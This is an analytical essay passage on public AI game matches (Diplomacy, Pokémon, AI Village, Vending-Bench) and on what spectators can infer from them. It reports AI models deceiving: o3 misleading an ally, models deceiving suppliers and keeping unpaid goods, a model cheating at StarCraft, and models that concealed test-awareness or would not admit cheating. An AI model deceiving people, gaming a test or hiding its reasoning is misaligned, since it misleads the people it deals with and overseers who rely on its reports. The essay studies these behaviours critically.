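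Results from a single story could be misleading, as in LieCraft, so each version needs about ten stories with different goods and buyers. Having 20 models play each story 20 times would take 8,000 short runs and give each model's rate of lying in each version a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points. Extra runs with goods that have no defects would roughly measure honest mistakes by showing how often a model misdescribes an item when it has nothing to gain.

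The researchers publish a prediction before anyone runs the work version, for instance that the models' ranking by lying rate in the game will have a correlation of at least 0.5 with their ranking in the work version. If the two rankings were unrelated, 20 independent models would produce a correlation that high about one time in eighty. Models from the same company aren't independent, so a chance result that high is somewhat more likely than that. Publishing the threshold in advance prevents the researchers from running several comparisons and reporting only the one that worked.

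These invented figures for three of the models show why the ranking matters more than the overall level:

| Model | Lies in the game | Lies at work if the tendency transfers | Lies at work if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 12% | 5% |
| B | 40% | 8% | 6% |
| C | 20% | 4% | 5% |

In both cases the models lie far less at work than in the game, as the permitted-play objection predicts. But if the tendency to lie transfers, a developer who had seen only the game results would know that A needed closer attention than C. Otherwise, those results would not help the developer choose between them.

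A low correlation could mean that lying in the game doesn't carry over to the laptop shop, or that the game didn't measure a stable tendency to lie. The researchers should test the second explanation by checking whether lying in five of the game stories predicts lying in the other five. They should also look for signs that the models recognised the laptop shop as a test, and report results separately for models that rarely did.

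A high correlation would make games a useful warning sign, but it wouldn't show that playing games makes a model dishonest, because a company that trains its models carefully for honesty would lower both rates. To test the effect of the games, researchers could train one copy of an open model on full-press Diplomacy and another for just as long on no-press, where players can't make false promises. They would then test both copies in the laptop shop.

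## How matches are presented to the public

Tens of thousands of people have watched models play Diplomacy, while few outside the field would read a study of how often models lie. Duffy, who built AI Diplomacy, hoped to reach this wider audience. In Every's launch article, he gives his barber as an example of someone who might care about the results.

### What makes a match easy to follow

A spectator needs to know who is playing, what each player wants, who is ahead and when the match will end. Chess makes all of this clear, and many viewers already know the rules. Far fewer people know Diplomacy, but newcomers can still tell France from Turkey and count each country's supply centres towards the 18 needed to win. They can also see that England broke a promise to help France, even if they don't understand the rules on support.

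Chess broadcasts depend on expert commentators because individual moves can be hard to follow. It takes a strong player to see why a quiet pawn move loses the game, though anyone can see that a queen has been captured.

In the Pokémon video games, the player explores a fictional region, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in battles. Someone who played the game as a child can tell at once when a model playing through the story is lost, even though there is no opposing model or running score. *On Getting Unstuck* reports that Claude repeatedly got stuck in a cave called Mt. Moon, and once concluded that it had to make all its Pokémon faint, again and again, to get out.

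AI Village, in which agents with their own computers pursue open-ended tasks, has no fixed rules and usually no winner. Its organisers make up for this by setting a new goal most Mondays and publishing a timeline with summaries. Some goals also have a number that anyone can follow, such as the amount raised for charity.

### The production of AI Diplomacy

Every launched AI Diplomacy on 5 June 2025 with 18 models, which played seven at a time. The website reduced the rules to five short points. Duffy's collaborator Tyler Marques built an animated 3D map that ran in a web browser, and the team added a synthetic narrator. Duffy explains in Every's account of the production that he wanted people to be able to leave the stream on in the background, so he spent about six hours with an AI music generator making a 20-minute track that could loop.

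Games lasted up to 36 hours, which suited background viewing. According to Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, one game covered more than 40 game years, compared with at most 25 in the later benchmark matches. Each of the seven models could send up to five messages per negotiation, for a total of 35 a turn. With two turns a year, a 40-year game could produce up to 2,800 messages, far more than most viewers would read.

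The stream's main attraction was that viewers could see more than the players. Alongside the map, it showed the models' private messages, their diaries and their ratings of one another. In the earlier example of Burgundy, viewers would read England's promise of support, see in its diary that it had accepted Germany's offer of Belgium, and then watch the English army hold. France would see only the promise and the hold. Viewers could therefore tell a planned betrayal from a miswritten order, provided the diary accurately reflected the model's plans.

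In one game, o3 played Italy and Gemini 2.5 Pro played Germany. Italy told Germany that they were allies while secretly working to bring it down. When Germany looked likely to win, Italy led a coalition to stop it, quietly kept Germany from being eliminated, and then won. A viewer who saw only the map would probably have missed most of this.

Every reported that almost 50,000 people watched on Twitch, a live-streaming site, and more than 60,000 read the launch article. The Twitch figure is presumably the total over the whole run, not the number watching at one time. Every also published the code, so a sceptical viewer could run new games instead of relying on the ones Every chose to describe.

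Many researchers asked for the show's game data, and in October 2025 Every spun the project out as Good Start Labs, a training-data business. The company therefore benefits when its matches look exciting or scientifically valuable, which is a reason to check its highlights against full results.

### Three other formats

| Format | Began | Published audience figure | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
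| AI Diplomacy | June 2025 | Almost 50,000 Twitch viewers | Continued by Good Start Labs from October 2025 |
| Game Arena | August 2025 | None in Google's two announcements | Chess, with poker and Werewolf added in February 2026 |
| Claude Plays Pokémon | February 2025 | About 2,000 people watching at one time | Claude finished Pokémon Red in 2026 |
| AI Village | April 2025 | No viewer count; about 15,000 newsletter subscribers in June 2025 | Live for four hours every weekday as of June 2026 |

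These figures count different things, so they can't be used to rank the four by popularity. The newsletter, for example, covers everything AI Digest publishes, and some subscribers may never have watched the Village.

Game Arena looks the most like televised sport. It opened with a three-day knockout tournament in which eight models played chess. Esports Radar lists the grandmasters Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura among the commentators. The models explained their moves as they played, and Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* advertised this as a way for viewers to see why a model had chosen a move. The matches were one-sided. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (PedroPinhata, 2025) reported that all four opening matches ended 4–0. o3 won the tournament without dropping a game.

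In February 2026, Game Arena streamed a poker tournament over three days, with highlights from Werewolf and chess. Kelly announced that the organisers would withhold the final poker ranking until the tournament ended. This kept viewers in suspense without affecting the measurements.

Twitch Plays Pokémon, a forerunner of the AI Pokémon streams, let viewers control the character by typing commands into the chat. Tubefilter (2024) reports that players took more than 16 days to finish the game in 2014, with 80,000 people playing at the peak and more than 15 million views in total. In *Claude Plays Pokémon*, which Anthropic employee David Hershey runs, a model makes the decisions and people only watch. Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?* reports about 2,000 viewers.

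A software engineer known as Joel Z, who has no affiliation with Google, then started a similar stream for Gemini. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Pokémon Red. It took several hundred hours and considerable technical help, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*. Claude did not finish Pokémon Red until 2026. Since then, Anthropic has shown Claude Fable 5 completing a later game, Pokémon FireRed, using only screenshots. Now that the original challenge has been met, a new stream would need a harder game or a different question to keep viewers unsure of the outcome.

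AI Village has no such end point. It began with four agents, and by June 2026 it had more than 15, which cost about $10,000 a month to run. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith explains that the agents share a group chat and can do almost anything a person can do on a computer. They have raised money, sold merchandise and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Supporters think this variety is the point. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who donated $100,000, compares the Village to a row of pictures an image generator has made from the same prompt over the years, which conveys progress better than a list of scores. The comparison is a little generous, because the Village's tasks change every week. One reader objected that people who see only a snapshot of an agent lost in its documents may conclude that agents are useless and miss how fast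 they are improving.

### What the public contributes

People can do more than watch, and researchers gain something different from each kind of participation.

| What people do | Example | What researchers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Play against or beside models | Cicero's online league | A human baseline |
| Write a prompt or build an agent | Softmax's Diplomacy arena, Pokémon contests | New strategies |
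| Vote on what models produce | Bad Cards, a party game | Data on people's preferences |
| Replay or analyse recorded games | AI Village's transcripts | Independent checks and findings |

Most games played only by models lack a human baseline. When Every launched AI Diplomacy, a team member said on the website Product Hunt that games against people would come next. Such games would show, for instance, whether a model that breaks half its promises is more treacherous than human players.

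Contests produce strategies that the organisers might never have thought of. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2025) describes a Pokémon competition with more than 100 teams, which had one track for battles between players and another for finishing the story quickly. The results showed considerable gaps between language models, agents trained specially for Pokémon and the best human players. Success in battles was also almost unrelated to scores on standard benchmarks, so the contest measured something that those benchmarks do not.

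Voting can yield far more data, because people do it for fun. In Bad Cards, players complete an absurd sentence and a judge picks the funniest answer. The game has millions of monthly players, and Good Start Labs uses the players' choices to rank models by how funny they are and to produce training data. In one respect, a judge's vote is better evidence than a survey answer, because the judge is trying to pick the funniest card rather than help a researcher. But the votes reflect the taste of people who like outrageous jokes, and that taste may not suit other uses, such as writing wedding speeches.

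Spectators can also repeat an experiment. Hershey released a starter kit for playing Pokémon with Claude, and qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* describes re-running the FireRed demonstration and reading the model's reasoning. Other viewers of the original stream used the prediction website Metaculus to forecast when Claude would finish. In a comment on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), one of them admits that the 2025 forecast was much too optimistic, partly because the commenter had been giving the other forecasters regular impressions of Claude's progress. The 2026 forecast was much more accurate.

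### Consent and data

People may play in these games without knowing that they are helping to test a program, as Cicero's opponents in the league did. Secrecy helps the research, because the later games with Cicero showed that people treat a program differently when they know they are facing one. A fair compromise would be to tell players in advance that any seat might belong to a program, and to tell them afterwards which one did.

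Old records raise a harder problem, because someone who played a game ten years ago could hardly have expected it to be used to train an AI system. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes training agents on more than a decade of battles between people. The battles were open to spectators, and the records showed only what a spectator would see, so the researchers first had to reconstruct what each player had known at the time. The harm seems small when the record contains only moves, but it could be much greater in Diplomacy, where players write thousands of private messages, sometimes to friends.

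A single vote for a joke in Bad Cards reveals little about a player, but a long series of votes linked to an account could reveal a good deal about that person's politics or prejudices. Every's announcement of the partnership mentions no way for players to opt out. Game operators that sell players' choices as training data should at least tell players so before they play and remove their names from the records.

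AI Village also affects people who never chose to take part, because its agents can send email and post online. The organisers found that agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be to recipients. Agents now need approval to contact a stranger, which the organisers grant only if the message should provide substantial value to that person. Agents can still reply freely to people who wrote to them first. More than a year of the Village's transcripts is now available to researchers, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing them. Anyone who has written to the agents may therefore appear in a research dataset.

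### A good experiment and a good show

The most obvious conflict is over the number of games, because viewers want one match with something at stake and researchers want hundreds of similar ones. Game Arena runs both. Its chess knockout had seven matches, but eight models can form 28 pairs, so most pairs never met on the stream. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised a separate ranking based on more than 100 games per pair. The organisers later put the number at more than 40 (quoted in Chessdom, 2025), but even 40 per pair comes to 1,120 games.

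o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, a score that fairly reflected which model was stronger but exaggerated the gap between them. In the longer ranking, their estimated ratings on a human scale were 1686 and 1395, which gives o3 an expected score of about 84% per game. If there were no draws, o3 would sweep a four-game match only about half the time.

Conditions should also stay the same throughout an experiment, but a stream becomes dull if the player is stuck for days. Joel Z adjusted Gemini's harness during the first Pokémon run and told viewers that this wasn't cheating, because the harness was still in development. That is a reasonable way to build an agent, but it makes the result hard to compare with anyone else's. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* warns that the two streams ran under different conditions and were "not a rigorous benchmark". Claude's harness changed too,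 but mostly to give less help rather than more. It lost general advice, hints about the images, and a second copy of Claude that had checked the first one's actions, which makes Claude's eventual win more impressive than its late date suggests.

*Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, the organiser's account of a later contest on the Gemini stream, describes a race between two versions of the model through the same game in the same harness. A race is more exciting than a solo run and makes for a fairer comparison, but this was only one race, so luck could account for a narrow win.

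Audience participation caused a similar problem for AI Village. Until August 2025, viewers could write in the agents' group chat, where they rescued agents that were stuck, sent them on odd errands and sometimes teased them. The organisers then closed the chat to see what the agents would do by themselves. This made the agents' behaviour easier to interpret but the Village less fun to follow. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 and only $510 in 2026, although the newer models were far more capable. She attributes the drop mainly to viewers losing enthusiasm, since most of the 2025 donations came from viewers. The 2026 agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which probably reduced donations further. The amount raised therefore depended on the audience's size and enthusiasm at least as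 much as on the agents' ability.

Colourful prompts and names make matches more memorable, but they also influence the players. DeepSeek-R1 opened one Diplomacy game by writing, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Duffy calls this aggression unprompted, but Every also reports that R1 changed its personality depending on which country it played. If so, the country's name acted as part of the prompt. Calling the powers "Player 1" to "Player 7" would remove that influence, but also much of the drama. Organisers could stream games with the historical names and run the games used for measurement under both sets of names.

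Highlights are the only practical way for most people to follow long games. Anthropic's video of Fable 5 compresses FireRed into 52 seconds, while Gemini's complete run through Pokémon Blue fills hundreds of hours on Twitch. In AI Village, 15 agents each working 20 hours a week produce 300 hours of activity weekly, and Binksmith acknowledges that the team doesn't look into much of it. Editors naturally pick the funniest or most alarming moments, so viewers can't tell from highlights how common such moments are. Patel's Clocktower benchmark avoids part of this problem by publishing hundreds of complete games alongside the few it describes. Highlights would also be more informative with a count beside them, such as "this happened in 3 of 60 games".

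Publishing everything live is risky when agents use real accounts. In the discussion below Kokotajlo's pitch, a member of the Village team says the team had hesitated to give the agents bank accounts because the agents might reveal the account details on the stream. The day before that comment, Gemini had posted its Twitter password on Twitter, and Twitter banned it. A short delay before broadcast, with passwords and private addresses removed, would protect the accounts and the people who write to them, with little loss to viewers or researchers.

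## What spectators can and cannot conclude

When Every opened AI Diplomacy to the public in June 2025, it wrote on the website Product Hunt that OpenAI's o3 had become "a master manipulator", while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". Both descriptions soon appeared in the press, and checking them shows how much people can learn from watching a few matches.

### What the 2025 claims rested on

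Every wrote of "countless games" on Product Hunt and of "dozens" in its newsletter. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) put the number of games at 15, which may leave out trial matches. Fifteen seven-player matches have 105 seats, so if the 18 models shared them equally, each played about six times. A model that betrayed an ally in a third of its games would have about a 9% chance of playing six games without a betrayal.

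There is good evidence that o3 lied in at least one game. According to Firstpost, o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was ready to "exploit German collapse". It is less clear that o3 won because it lied. When Duffy and colleagues later switched off negotiation, so that no player could make a false promise, o3 still beat Kimi-K2.

The claim about Claude is harder to support, because a few peaceful games can't show that a model never betrays anyone. One episode that Firstpost retells even suggests that Claude did betray an ally. Claude started as Gemini's ally, but o3 persuaded it to change sides with the prospect of a four-way draw, then betrayed and eliminated it. Although Claude comes across as the victim, it had also left Gemini without an ally, and whether that was a betrayal depends on what Claude had promised.

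Later measurements did not settle either claim. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models, but not those of o3 or Claude Opus 4. They found that the more supply centres a model held, the less friendly it rated the other powers, with Claude Opus 4 the only exception. This exception fits the description of Claude Opus 4 as a peaceful player, although a model can rate a power as friendly and still attack it.

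The other powers kept giving o3 good ratings even when its army was large. Both a skilled liar and a dependable ally would get such ratings. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take its allies' territory, which is almost the opposite of how Every had portrayed it two months earlier.

### From one version to a whole company

Some reports turned these descriptions into traits of companies or countries. Firstpost called o3 "ChatGPT 3.0", confusing one model with an app that offers several, and compared the threats made by DeepSeek's R1 to China's "wolf warrior" diplomats. In *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, Lacort and Alfaro called Claude Opus 4 a "self-destructive pacifist" and attributed each model's personality to its creators' values. They wrote that Claude upheld Anthropic's safety principles and that o3 displayed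 the ruthless efficiency prized in Silicon Valley.

R1's personality changed with the country it played, so its Chinese origin can't fully explain its threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so the local business culture can't explain why their models differed.

Other Claude models have behaved very differently from the pacifist of 2025:

| Model | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
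| Claude Opus 4 | AI Diplomacy | Refused to betray anyone, by the organisers' account |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Payne's nuclear crises | Kept its word at low stakes, then often went further than it had signalled |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single-round dilemmas | Defected nearly every time |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ten-round prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated more than any of the other 24 models |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Vending-Bench | Deceived its suppliers |

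Claude Sonnet 4 is from the same generation as Opus 4, yet Payne calls it "the master" at building a reputation and then exploiting it, though only in games without a deadline. Vending-Bench is a business simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500, and tries to earn the highest profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. In the September 2026 Diplomacy chart, Claude models lied the most.

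Both the model and the setting change from row to row, so the table can't show that Claude has become less honest. Giving successive versions the same test is more informative. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) did this outside games in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asking models to argue for harmful causes such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models had improved, with the newer ones almost never complying, but Google's had got worse, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

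OpenAI's models gained two opposite reputations in the same year. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* covered the prisoner's dilemma tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, who found OpenAI's models "hopeful" and "trusting". But the more advanced OpenAI model in those tournaments was GPT-4o mini, a small model that has little in common with o3 except its developer.

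The habit continued into 2026. After GPT-6 Astra ran somebody else's StarCraft bot, Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quoted a magazine that traced OpenAI's "history of creating deceitful models" back almost a decade. The magazine's early example was a program that used glitches to finish a Sonic the Hedgehog game faster, though exploiting a glitch doesn't deceive anyone.

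A company's models can still share tendencies, because the company may train them in similar ways. Affonso found that Anthropic's four larger models cooperated at nearly the same rate. So a finding about one version is a good reason to run the same test on the next, but it can't replace that test.

### Four ways to misread a match

Spectators can mistake a single episode for a habit. Every's newsletter described a game in which QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model playing England, wrote 300-word messages and was soon eliminated. Lacort and Alfaro's article turned this into "early eliminations" brought on by "analysis paralysis". QwQ may have lost early several times, but a viewer who has seen one such game would need to know how many others it played, and whether models that wrote short messages survived longer.

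Spectators can also easily mistake behaviour that a game requires for a player's own tendencies. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash and three colleagues designed a four-player game in which nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. *So Long Sucker*, named after that game, describes 162 matches among four language models in January 2026. *Deception Scales*, a website about the experiment, classes three of them as "liars", but even an honest player would have to betray somebody to win. Dishonesty is stronger evidence of a player's tendencies when the player could have won honestly, as in Vending-Bench, where a shopkeeper can make money while paying the bills. When GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for there, spectators could learn more about its tendencies than from any betrayal in Nash's game.

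Threats can also mislead spectators, because language models write vivid ones easily. R1 opened the game of Diplomacy by threatening to burn a rival's fleet in the Black Sea. In Every's launch article, Duffy took this as a sign that an AI had "just decided, unprompted" that aggression was its best course. But no fleet starts the game in the Black Sea. Russia's southern fleet starts in Sevastopol and Turkey's starts in Ankara. Even if one of them moved in on the first turn, nobody could drive it out until the second.

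R1 may have been bluffing, or it may have been imitating the way players talk. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who know the truth and misrepresent it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Some of the models' fiercest lines may be bullshit in this sense. A viewer can judge whether a threat was serious by looking at the orders that followed it.

Finally, winning a game doesn't show that a model is good at everything. GPT-6 Astra came first in Patel's Clocktower benchmark and has the highest average in Vending-Bench, at $15,515, but it lost heavily at StarCraft in October 2026. Those defeats also show little about its general intelligence, because the contest tested how good a bot it could write in an hour.

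The developer of the Civilization agent that bombed Toulouse builds AI for governments. One match cannot establish that AI could now help to govern, or that it is unfit even for a board game, though the subtitle of *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* draws both of these opposite conclusions. The agent ran a strong economy but overlooked a slow threat for a hundred turns. Before giving a similar agent real work, an official should ask which of those two skills the job needs. Watching for a gradual rise in hospital waiting times, for example, requires noticing slow changes, which this agent failed to do.

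### What displayed reasoning adds

Private diaries are the most valuable thing that viewers of AI Diplomacy see. Without o3's diary, they could have mistaken its betrayal of Germany for a change of plan.

A diary is still only text that the harness prompts the model to write, and it may leave out the real reason for a move. Some models write nothing. In the *So Long Sucker* matches, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS never used the tool for private thoughts. *Deception Scales* lists this among its reasons for calling GPT-OSS a bullshitter, meaning a player with no consistent plan. But a model can plan without using the tool, so the lack of notes does not show that GPT-OSS had no plan.

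Recent tests outside games give more reason for caution. One Claude Mythos model acted as though it knew it was being tested, but wrote nothing to suggest that it knew. Constantin reports that most of the models UK AISI caught cheating would not admit it when asked.

The diaries in AI Diplomacy probably influence play more than most agents' diaries do. In the harness that Duffy and colleagues released, a model chooses its orders without seeing the full conversations, so it has to rely on the summary in its diary. Researchers could test the diary's influence by pausing a match just before the orders, changing "I will keep my promise to Germany" to "I will break my promise to Germany", and replaying the turn. If the orders rarely changed, the diary would be closer to a commentary on the model's decisions than a plan for them.

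Viewers can run a rougher check by predicting a model's orders from its diary before each turn while a friend predicts them from the map alone. If the friend does just as well, the diary adds little information about the model's next moves.

### What audiences take away

Organisers publish viewer numbers, but these don't show what viewers learned or whether they came to trust the models more. The closest evidence comes from people who played against Cicero. They marked its messages as lies about twice as often as other people's, although it broke fewer commitments. Lee reports that people also lied more to Cicero once they recognised it as an AI. Knowing that a player is a program may therefore lower trust, whether or not the program is trustworthy. Spectators could react differently, since they have no stake in the game and can read the diaries.

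One of the viewers who forecast when Claude would finish Pokémon Red had followed the stream closely and was still far too optimistic in 2025. This single case is limited evidence about how well spectators understand what they watch.

People readily see minds in things that move with apparent purpose. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and nearly all described the shapes as characters with motives. Language models also talk, which presumably makes the effect stronger.

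"Betrayal" is a fair word for what o3 did. Training shaped o3, but it also recorded in its diary that it had misled Germany on purpose and was ready to profit from Germany's collapse. Lacort and Alfaro themselves therefore go too far when they warn that viewers see betrayal where there is "only parameter optimization". Viewers can compare a stated plan with the orders that follow, but they can't conclude from a string of defeats that Astra was "frustrated".

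### Who gains from the story

AI companies benefit when their models win in public, and some help run or supply the contests. Google DeepMind co-runs Game Arena, where its Gemini models compete. OpenAI, Cohere and the model-access service OpenRouter gave free use of models to Duffy and colleagues, who state that the donors had no role in the study's design or analysis. There is no sign that the gifts affected the scores, but they may have affected which models were tested, since running o3 through the benchmark cost $250. Four of the twelve models in the published ranking came from OpenAI or Cohere, and none came from Anthropic.

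A defeat can also be good publicity for a company that sells itself on safety, if people hear that its model lost rather than betray an ally.

Organisers need drama, so they may select the most treacherous moments even when the games are real and the quotations accurate. Every's launch article opened with R1's threat, while only paying subscribers could read its account of how each model had played.

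Duffy argues that AI companies optimise for whatever people treat as an important measure. His example is the programmer Simon Willison, who for years asked models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, until Google mentioned the test in a keynote. According to Duffy, if a model succeeds at such a test 10% of the time, the company can train the next one on the successful examples until it succeeds 90% of the time.

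CodeSOTA already uses this as a selling point for Diplomacy. Its listing for developers, *Diplomacy Arena*, promises that "training on it can still move yours", meaning the buyer's score. The top five models in the listing score between 57% and 60%, so a little practice could lift a model several places without making it better at anything else. If the successful examples it trained on were games won through betrayal, the model would practise betrayal too.

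### Are matches better than score tables?

Patel makes the best case for watching. He finds it easy to "lose the plot" when looking only at benchmark improvements, and he was struck by seeing the models' plays. Astra leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 430 Elo points, but nobody could guess from that lead that a Demon had its own teammate executed to win the town's trust. In Vending-Bench, GPT-6 Sol has a much higher bank balance than Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5, but only the transcripts show that all three deceived their suppliers.

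Matches are much worse at showing how often something happens or which of two models is better. In the benchmark that followed the June 2025 stream, o3's lead over the next five models was too small to rule out luck, though viewers of the stream could reasonably have concluded that it was far ahead. They also could not have worked out from the stream that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke about a third of its promises and Kimi-K2 about half.

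Patel is right about discovering what models can do, but tables remain the better guide to what they usually do. An organiser could test this by splitting an audience into three groups and showing one the highlights, another a full match with diaries, and the third only a table of broken promises. Each group would then predict how often each model would keep its word in twenty new matches and what kinds of mistake it would make. The group that saw the table would probably best predict how often models keep their word, while the group that saw the full match would probably best predict their mistakes. The highlights group might well do worse than people who had seen nothing.

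### A checklist for viewers and journalists

- **Number of games.** How many did this model play, and in how many did the reported behaviour occur?
- **Prompt.** Did the instructions or the rules call for aggression or deception?
- **Opponents.** Were they people, strong models or weak ones? Kimi-K2 was aggressive against weak models and restrained against strong ones.
- **Model version.** Which exact model played, and has anyone repeated the test on its successor?
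- **Who ran it.** Does the organiser sell a model, training data or subscriptions, and who paid for the games?
- **Open logs.** Can outsiders read every match, including the dull ones, and run the code themselves?
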